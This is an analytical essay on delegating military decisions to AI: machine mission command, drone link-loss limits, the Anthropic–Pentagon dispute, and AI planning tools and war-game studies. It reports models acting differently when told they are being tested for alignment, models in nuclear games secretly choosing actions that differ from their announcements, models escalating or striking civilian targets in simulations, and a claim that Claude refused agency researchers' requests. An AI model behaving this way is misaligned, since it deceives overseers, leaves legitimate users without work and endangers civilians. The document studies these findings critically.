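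Inferences about people are harder still, as the disputes over targeting in Gaza show. Civilians lose their legal protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a person's status therefore depends on what they are doing at the time and in what circumstances, which a program that matches features cannot infer. She accepts software that displays information and leaves the assessment to people, but objects to software that produces finished target profiles, because the operator who approves one lacks the context that gave the data their meaning. Villar reasons from how such systems work and does not report on operators using them. Her conclusion goes too far where the operator can open the original images and ask for more. But she is right that answering "what is there?" can require a legal judgement. A commander can safely delegate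 much of the sorting, but has to set the categories and decide how serious each kind of error is, or at least know who made those decisions.

### Mission command

Armies already use mission command to delegate decisions whose details nobody can foresee. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces it to the Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when distance and speed had made it impossible for one headquarters to direct a whole battle. Mission command centres on the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises the intent in Australian doctrine as a statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state.

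Knowing the purpose of an order lets a subordinate depart from the plan. Suppose a brigade has to withdraw by evening, and its commander orders a company to block enemy armour at a bridge until dark. If the company's captain finds tanks fording the river two kilometres downstream, holding the bridge no longer protects the withdrawal. A captain who knows the purpose can move the company downstream without asking, while one who knows only the task will stay at the bridge.

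When commanders delegate decisions, subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within the limits set for them. Commanders and subordinates need a shared understanding of the problem, trust in one another and a willingness to accept risk. US Army doctrine, quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025), also requires commanders, staffs and subordinates to be competent.

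NATO defines mission command as centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that this definition is nearly empty if taken literally, since even the Russian army, which commands by detailed orders, leaves execution to subordinates. Mission command also requires that subordinates be free to make decisions. A drone that follows a route someone else has plotted is therefore only executing an order. Applying mission command to machines would mean letting them make decisions, which is a far more ambitious proposal than it first sounds.

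### Extending it to machines

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command". They take meaningful human control to require a person who watches the machine and can intervene. An enemy can prevent that by jamming the link, and constant supervision also gives up much of the machine's speed. Under their proposal, the commander would state the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would work out how to proceed. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, modelled such orders on patients' advance directives for medical care.

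They illustrate the idea with a fictional evacuation. A munition wounds a soldier, and air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander turns to an unmanned ground vehicle, which offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time.

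On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to send a message but fails because it is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the notification partway through the detour and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as what a good human subordinate would have done. They use the story to revise a 2020 assessment in which Bunker judged that mutual trust did not apply to machines and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative applied only partly. They leave trust at "no" and raise the other four to "yes", though they describe the understanding as functional and the initiative as bounded. The story is weak support for these changes because the vehicle was written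 to behave well. It can show that the idea is coherent, but not that a real machine would do the same. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that researchers have not measured, formalised or even defined the machine's side of shared understanding.

The detour also shows a gap in the order. The commander told the vehicle to report a longer delay but did not say what to do if the report did not arrive. If the 7 percent came on top of the earlier slowdown, the total was 9 or 10 percent, about twice the limit. Because the approval came when the vehicle was already on its way, it gave the commander very little control.

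Continuing was probably right for the vehicle carrying the wounded soldier, because stopping could have killed him. But an armed drone might have orders that confine it to one stretch of road. If the target leaves that area while the link is dead, and the program calculates that pursuit serves the commander's intent, the same reasoning leads to an attack in a place that nobody has checked for civilians. Stopping an attack usually means missing a target, so an armed machine that cannot get an answer should normally break off. Missile defence is an exception, and the commander has to identify any others beforehand.

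### Where the analogy fails

Human subordinates interpret orders using a great deal that the commander never wrote down. John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who studied German command methods, attributed their success to what officers left unstated. Officers who have trained together know that "hold the bridge" does not permit them to shell the hospital next to it. Machine-learning systems can learn some unstated rules from examples, but the commander has much less reason to assume that they have learned the right ones. People also misread what machines do. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers may treat it like a loyal dog, although its behaviour results from a quirk in how its designers scored familiar data.

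A subordinate can also object. The vehicle in the story can usefully report that it cannot keep to a limit and propose an alternative. A lieutenant can also tell the commander that the purpose is mistaken or the order is illegal, and has a duty to refuse a clearly criminal order. Some language models refuse requests, but they do so because of how a company trained them, and the company may have had quite different situations in mind.

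Finally, a machine cannot stand trial for a decision as a lieutenant can. Hepworth and colleagues answer that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions precedes every deployment, and they would ensure accountability at the level of the whole unit. That chain does exist, but the tracing condition described earlier requires that someone in it understood what the machine could do. Spreading responsibility across a unit may make that person harder to find.

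Human subordinates misunderstand orders and break laws, and some machines will make fewer mistakes at some tasks. But a commander who delegates to a machine cannot talk an order through with it beforehand or hold it to account afterwards. An order to a machine therefore has to spell out much of what could be left unsaid in an order to a captain.

### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a battalion commander wants to destroy a self-propelled howitzer at the edge of a wood. The operator flies a one-way attack drone towards it, recognises the gun on the video and marks it. The drone flies at 25 metres a second, and the staff expect jamming to cut the link about 750 metres out. For the last 30 seconds, nobody can see the video or recall the drone. The commander can decline to attack under those conditions, or can delegate the last 30 seconds with limits like these:

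| Limit | Setting | Who may change it before the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Self-propelled howitzers only | The battalion commander |
| Individual target | The gun the operator marked, with no substitute | The operator, by marking another gun after the same checks |
| Area | Within 100 metres of the marked position | The commander; the operator may only reduce it |
| Time | 35 seconds after the link fails | The commander; the operator may only shorten it |
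| Conditions for stopping | The camera loses the gun for one second, the match falls below the approved threshold, or the software detects a person or another vehicle beside the gun | The commander; the operator may add conditions |
| Action on stopping | Turn towards an empty field and disarm | The commander |

Once the link has failed, nobody can intervene, so each limit has to work on its own. The drone must not extend its own time or area, even if its software calculates that a few more seconds would lead to a hit. Engineers also must not alter the recognition software after the commander has approved the settings, because a new version may make different mistakes at the same threshold.

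The ban on substitute targets matters most. The operator has looked at one howitzer and its surroundings. If the drone is allowed to search for another, it might find one in a village that the operator never saw. The order would then delegate the choice of target as well as the final approach, and the commander would need to know about every place the drone could reach.

Even the narrow version leaves a risk that a vehicle outside the picture when the link failed will be next to the gun at impact, since a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds. The software may not recognise the vehicle, so the commander should know about the roads and houses within that distance before approving the attack. Villar objects that autonomous weapons rely on a general judgement made in advance, while the law requires judgement case by case. The objection has less force here,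 where the commander judges an attack on one gun half a minute before impact, than it would against a drone that searches a road for an hour. It still applies, because the commander has to predict what will happen in that half minute.

Ukraine faces this problem on a large scale. Jammers disrupt control signals, and drones can lose radio contact behind trees or a hill as they descend towards a target. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which a camera and a small onboard computer keep the drone on course after the operator marks a target. The final attacks without human approval that Bode mentions could come from a drone that follows a gun its operator chose, or from one that picks its own target at the end. The first resembles the table above, but the second delegates much more, and a commander who buys such a system needs to know which kind it is.

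Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the operator can steer until impact. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but a commander who can accept those drawbacks may not need to delegate control in the last seconds.

### Shared data and the pull towards the centre

Delegation also depends on who can see the battlefield. A general has little choice but to trust a captain at a river crossing that only she can see. If drone video reaches every headquarters, the general can watch her company and tell her where to put each vehicle.

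Matei and Reed argue that shared data strengthens junior personnel. Their main example is Ukraine's Delta system, which puts information from drones and other sources on a common map for the whole military. They describe an intelligence officer near Bakhmut who sees a single relevant alert, requests a strike through the system and leaves the wider analysis to headquarters. They want detailed data to flow up and short, selected information to flow down. They cite research which found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

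This evidence is limited because the Bakhmut scene is an illustration, and Matei and Reed do not measure how many decisions juniors took before and after Delta arrived. In a NATO exercise in July 2024, Delta worked with 15 command systems from 10 countries. This shows that the systems can share data, but not who makes decisions at the receiving end. The officer also has less freedom than it seems, since he can act only on the information that the software and its administrators make available.

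Matei and Reed themselves warn that the same visibility can tempt senior commanders to micromanage every tactical decision. The French army provides some evidence of this, having observed that certain "centralising digital tools" can slow, paralyse or discourage subordinates' initiative. This is the army's judgement of its own tools and it gives no figures, but it has little reason to invent such a criticism of itself.

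Centralisation is sometimes the right choice. A division with six long-range missiles cannot let every company fire one, and a joint attack may need close coordination for an hour before junior commanders can make their own decisions again. Centralisation becomes a problem when senior commanders intervene simply because they can. A headquarters could let them watch freely but allow them to bypass an intermediate commander only for reasons listed in advance, and count how often they do so. It could also cut the data link without warning during an exercise, because captains who have received detailed instructions for months may find it hard to act without them.

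### Nuclear decisions

Some decisions should stay with people however well a machine performs. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control of, and involvement in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political commitments and have no inspection system to verify them.

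The 2022 pledge is broader because it includes the word "informing". A president who keeps the sole right to order a launch may still depend on a program's inference that missiles are on their way. That program also has a threshold, and if engineers set it without political leaders understanding the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, the leaders have given away part of the judgement behind the launch decision.

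### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit which decisions a military delegates to a machine. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the April court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later opinion, reports that Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared it a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its products removed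 within 180 days.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no wish to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic had also ruled out such weapons, so its dispute with the Pentagon was over who may set the limit.

The Pentagon's side mainly argues that armed forces answer to elected leaders and must be able to rely on their tools in action. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the appeals court that Claude had refused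 to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had called a potential operation a breach of its terms. The government feared that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Anthropic's supporters reply that the government could have bought another product without labelling the company a danger. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the court the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons later. The officials also warned that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the reported refusals and that the government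 dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was deployed.

The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon made its two designations under different statutes. In August a California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that one designation went beyond what its statute allowed and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute behind it does not require malicious intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that it was enough for the majority that Claude's training could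 constrain operations. The majority also found that the designation was a response to the failed contract talks and was unrelated to Anthropic's public statements.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, treated the request as still pending and expected the court to grant it. For now, the California injunction blocks one designation, and the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic's products under the other.

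Neither court had to decide whether a company ought to set such limits. A supplier may know better than its customers where a model is unreliable, which is a good reason to let it refuse a sale. This is a weaker reason to let the supplier judge individual operations, because it lacks the military intelligence to assess them and is not legally responsible for them. Anthropic's restriction on weapons would also leave most problems with decision support unsolved, since it permits a strike that an officer approves after a few seconds' thought.

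A commander cannot settle the terms of the contract, but can find out what the model will do. Lawyers can discuss a contractual ban before an operation, but a refusal that comes from the model's training may appear during one, for example when an analyst asks for a summary of intercepted messages and gets none. Staff should test the requests they expect to make under realistic conditions, repeat the tests after every change of model, and keep a way of doing the work without the model.

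## Planning an operation with machine-generated options

A planning staff turns an order into a few courses of action, which are outline plans for achieving the same aim by different means, and the commander chooses one. Software can now draft these plans in seconds. A commander who uses it gets options sooner, but depends more on the wording of the request, the assumptions in each draft and the rule used to rank the plans.

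Suppose a brigade has two days to open a supply route to a besieged town. Its commander forms a planning team. Such teams are temporary groups of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics and other branches, according to the American defence publication War on the Rocks. The team analyses the mission, develops courses of action, compares them and recommends one.

### Understanding the mission

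The team first works out what the order requires, what it forbids and what nobody knows yet. A language model can draft these lists from several hundred pages of orders and reports. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college in which a staff of 14 students analysed a mission in the usual way. Two other students did the same work with AI agents on a Palantir platform. The agents drafted the running estimates and the intelligence analysis.

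Cutting the team from 14 people to two also means that 12 fewer people learn the material by working through it. An officer who had spent the morning studying the bridges near the town might know that the load limit for one of them dates from before the spring floods. A machine's summary may give only the number. If the limit is wrong, every plan that sends loaded trucks over the bridge fails, and comparing those plans will not expose the error because they all share it.

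The wording of the request matters as much. If an officer types "plan an attack along the main road", the drafts will be attacks along the main road. A local ceasefire or an airdrop might also get food into the town, but the team will have ruled them out without discussing them.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested a narrower use of language models, looking up information in doctrine. Their system runs on one laptop-grade computer with no internet connection, searches Brazilian Air Force manuals and cites the passages behind its answers. It handles images as well as text. The system and four of the air force's image analysts, who could consult the manual, took the same ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas. Both scored 8 out of 10, but the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the system took 7.1.

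The analysts also wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand of the task at 6 out of 7, but they never used the system, so the pilot does not show whether it would improve their reports. The test was about the contents of a manual, and knowledge of a manual is much easier to score than a judgement about what a radar on a hilltop means for the brigade's plan.

### Drafting courses of action

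Two kinds of software can draft plans. An optimiser searches combinations of routes, units and timings for the one that scores highest within limits set by its engineers. It cannot find a plan that uses a move the engineers did not include. A language model writes a plan in prose and can suggest unusual moves, including some that no unit could carry out.

The US Air Force compared people with tools that generate options in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025.

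| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Quality, according to the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Solve battle-management problems | Baseline | Seven times as fast | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September | Draft courses of action across several services | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97 percent valid for the best tool, 48 percent for people |

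Breaking Defense, which covers the defence industry, took the DASH 1 figures from an Air Force press release. For DASH 2, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software that ranks the available weapons for each target. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, did the task without the software and then with it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on their performance and workload.

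Accounts of DASH 2's results differ on both accuracy and speed. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), saying that not all the machine's plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain in speed from plans per second, while the colonel in charge, John Ohlund, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that recommendations arrived sixteen times faster.

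Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans during a fight, so the ranking determines which ones the commander sees. Ohlund said that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. At that rate, about 90 plans in a list of 300 would be invalid. Ohlund added that a single correction would have raised the valid share to more than 90 percent.

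DASH 3 came closest to the brigade's problem. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official Air Force account, describes American, Canadian and British operators working with seven software teams on problems such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. Ohlund himself listed the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, put the operators under stress and gave them one hour. Most of the operators knew little beyond air operations. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and adapted the written guidance so its software could use them. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

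The headline comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, so the best human team might have scored well above 48 percent. The Air Force, which runs the programme, evaluated the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the scorers or gives the number of plans.

A commander needs only one valid plan, so the staff's disadvantage may be smaller than 97 against 48 percent suggests, even if those percentages are right. If each human plan has a 48 percent chance of being valid and a staff writes three, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 percent. This assumes that the plans fail independently. The chance is lower if the same misunderstanding affects all three, and somebody still has to recognise the valid plan. "Valid" also means only that a plan could work, not that the commander should choose it.

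### Comparing plans and finding the weights

Before comparing plans, a staff usually plays out each one against the enemy's likely responses. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that the US staff college used language models for this step. It presents the trial as an example for the wider army, but this is the organisers' judgement of their own experiment.

A staff may then score each plan against several criteria and combine the scores. Suppose the brigade's software rates three plans from 0 to 10, where a higher number is better:

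| Plan | Speed | Safety of troops | Safety of civilians | Total, equal weights | Total, speed counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road through a village | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.75 |
| Hill track | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Night river crossing | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5.7 | 5.75 |

Each total is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the hill track ranks first. If speed counts for half and the other two criteria for a quarter each, the main road ranks first. The two plans swap ranks once the weight on speed rises from 33 to 39 percent, with the rest split equally. A commander who sees only "1. Main road" cannot tell that such a small change in the weights can alter the result.

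Adding up scores also lets a plan's speed offset the danger it poses to the village. A commander who does not accept that trade-off should set a minimum score for civilian safety. A minimum of 5, for example, would rule out the main road whatever the weights are.

The river crossing comes last both times. It depends on surprise, which the table does not measure. Peter Layton argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* that this is a general tendency. Software can count destroyed vehicles and used ammunition but cannot calculate how an enemy commander's will might collapse, so staffs that rely on it may drift towards wars of attrition. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, also warns against overreliance on numerical measures. Layton suggests that Ukraine's Delta system might have contributed to the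 shift to static fighting in 2023, but calls the idea "unprovable". Minefields and trenches are a simpler explanation, and the river crossing is a clearer example of the danger.

Language models also weigh considerations against each other, using weights that nobody has written down. Chupilkin (2026) estimated these weights in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. He told 20 recent models that they led a country and asked them to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He set each of five factors to high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the experiment with this sentence added at the top: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

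Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell in all 20 models. The apparent weights also changed. The factor with the largest effect was the chance of success in 17 models without the sentence, and civilian victims in 12 models with it. This happened mainly because the weights on success and domestic support fell, while the average weight on civilian victims hardly changed.

A language model's ranking may therefore depend on an instruction that the commander has never seen, such as one the supplier adds before every request. Chupilkin asked whether to start a war and described the facts only as high or low, so his results do not show how much one sentence in the prompt would change a brigade's plan. But a staff can use his method by changing one fact or phrase at a time and noting when the ranking changes.

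### Choosing from the list

As in the refinery strike, the commander chooses from a short list that others have drawn up. If every plan on the list is an attack, someone has to speak up at the briefing to suggest waiting.

Menus influence models too, which makes simulations hard to interpret. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts to measure legal and moral risk. In each, one model controlled six fictional nations for 14 turns and chose three actions per nation per turn from a menu of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

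Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run and made at least one in two thirds of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.50 and made at least one in about a third of its runs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 and made at least one in a sixth. Drinkall assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each strike on a dual-use or civilian target. The average expected number rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

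Six nations each choosing three actions per turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and random picks from the menu would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets. All three models therefore avoided such targets most of the time, although even one strike on a refugee camp would be a grave crime. Drinkall concedes that the menu may have encouraged aggression because half its options were strikes, and each of his death estimates is based on only three past incidents. The three models are also older than those in Chupilkin's study. The benchmark is a better guide to differences between models than to what any of them would recommend in a headquarters. A military should measure a model's tendencies before choosing it.

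### Crisis simulations

Drinkall adapted his set-up from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 acted as national leaders and several of them escalated. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models in that comparison were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. These results are now dated because companies have replaced the models several times.

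Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games in which two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Deadlines coincided with large changes in behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900, above the level for threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. The samples are small, and Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of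 the rest of the scenario. The results are still a good reason to test a planning tool at the pace at which staff will use it.

Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in any game. A staff that wants to consider withdrawal or negotiation may therefore have to develop that plan itself.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four political exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. The students had three to six options for each choice, so picking at random would have matched them about 17 to 33 percent of the time, close to the second-round figures. Low agreement does not show that the models chose badly, because the students were still learning and nobody had shown their choices to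 be good. The models' explanations also focused on stability and cooperation and contained little reasoning about adversaries, which is a serious weakness in a plan that an enemy will try to defeat.

In all these simulations the model gives the orders. A commander using a planning tool can reject its advice, ask for something else or leave it unread, and none of the simulations measured what commanders do. DASH had officers work with software, but the published figures cover the speed, number and validity of the plans, not how often officers changed or rejected a recommendation. A more useful trial would give comparable staffs the same problem, some with the tool and some without, plant a flaw in some of the machine's plans and record which plans the commanders adopted.

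### Command intuition

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that tools that generate planning options weaken the commander's judgement as well as the plan. They start from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop this ability by repeatedly forming their own judgements, so they get less practice if software does the drafting. They will need the ability most when data are missing or the enemy has falsified the data.

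Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that staffs develop automation bias, that commanders who rely on similar models will miss the same surprises, and that the software's design hides political and ethical choices. The weight given to speed in the brigade's table is one such choice. Evidence on how similar the models are is mixed. Solopova and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another only slightly more than with the students, and Drinkall's three models differed considerably. The risk of missing the same surprises is greatest when a whole alliance plans with a single model.

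The main reply is that machines show officers options they would have missed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop at DASH 2 that when he needed a sensor, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, but that a satellite might do the job without endangering the aircraft. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant at DASH 3, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

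Mucheberger also said that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. An officer can learn from a list that a satellite is available and still be unable to tell whether it will see through the clouds in time. More options broaden an officer's judgement only to the extent that the officer can assess them, and a two-week experiment cannot show what happens to that ability over a career. Much depends on whether the officer sketches a plan before opening the machine's list, because an officer who opens the list first may get the extra options without the practice in planning.

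### A practice for the planning team

The commander should therefore write the intent before anyone uses the tool. For the besieged town, it might read: "Get forty trucks of food into the town by Thursday evening. Keep the fighting out of the village. Hold one battalion in reserve." One or two officers then outline a plan by hand. The staff can judge every machine-generated plan against an aim written without the machine, and can see which of the commander's limits the plan relaxes.

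Next, the team should ask for the options the software rejected and the limit or score that excluded each one. It should request at least one plan that avoids an attack and one that would work if a central assumption, such as the strength of the bridge, were false. A language model's explanation may leave out what influenced its answer, so the team should also rerun the request with different weights and wording.

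A second team should then attack the preferred plan, because a plan tested only against a weak opponent will look better than it is. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) illustrates this with 150 synthetic scenarios. A fixed plan won 90 percent of the time against an opponent that made a single random response. The same plan won 81 or 82 percent of the time against an opponent that picked the best of eight responses, depending on how the opponent judged the responses, and 70 percent against a stand-in for a language model. The drop may be much larger or smaller in a real war.

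The attackers should not have helped to write the plan. If they use software, it should run a different model from the one that generated the options, because that model may repeat its own assumptions. At the speeds reported for DASH 3, a tool saves about 18 minutes on each round of drafting, and the commander can give that time to the attackers. They might notice that the enemy can block the hill track by felling trees at a single bend. If so, the commander should reconsider the night river crossing, which came last in both rankings.

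## Keeping target intelligence current: the Minab school strike

A staff can test its plan against every likely enemy move and still fail because the plan relies on an outdated fact, such as the load limit of the bridge near the besieged town. Target records are especially likely to be outdated because armed forces compile them years before a war, and in the meantime people put up walls, move out of buildings and find new uses for them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on an old record that treated the school as part of a naval base.

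### How a building becomes a target record

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which gathers intelligence for the Pentagon, keeps a database of potential targets. Each target has a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The entry gives the site a fixed identity that analysts, planners and programs can all use.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. The DIA is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one, so the people who choose targets may never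 see what analysts record in them.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps its own list of targets for a possible war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the command lists and reviews "deliberate" targets, which planners select in advance. The list grows over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

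An analyst should vet a target, as in the refinery case, when new information about the site arrives and again before an attack. Vetting means comparing a recent image with the older one and searching public maps and business listings. The Decoder reports that it is optional in US doctrine. According to a former defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a building may not get another look until someone considers striking it. This saves work, understandably, when there are thousands of entries and few analysts, but it leaves the most important check to the last days before a war, when analysts have the least time.

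An old entry in a target file looks more authoritative after each stage of review. For example, a building may be listed as a naval barracks. One specialist adds exact coordinates, another picks a weapon that would destroy a building of that size, and a third estimates the harm to people in the houses around it. A lawyer confirms that an enemy barracks is a lawful target. All of this work may be recent and correct, yet nobody has checked whether the building is a barracks. The estimate of civilian harm may even leave out the people inside, because the specialist assumes they are sailors. The commander sees several recent dates and signatures, but if five reviewers relied on the same old image, the file still contains only one piece of evidence about what the building is.

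### Minab before the war

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps inside one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). NBC News, as cited by Gizmodo, dated the separation to about 15 years before the strike, while the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that builders seem to have finished the walls and entrances by 2017. Even the latest of these dates is about nine years before the strike.

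An image of the school from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. The school was not hidden, and Albergotti writes, citing Reuters, that even a scan of Iranian business listings found it.

Outsiders can check the satellite images, but what happened inside the US intelligence system is known only from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They told the Los Angeles Times that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated its entry in the database.

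The Decoder, citing the New York Times, adds that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there, and a careful look at it might have been enough to identify the school. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Both accounts could be true if someone added a newer image to the file without updating the older classification.

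### The last weeks of preparation

The administration wanted an air assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that this left less time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in several minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which may help explain why an old naval record had received so little care.

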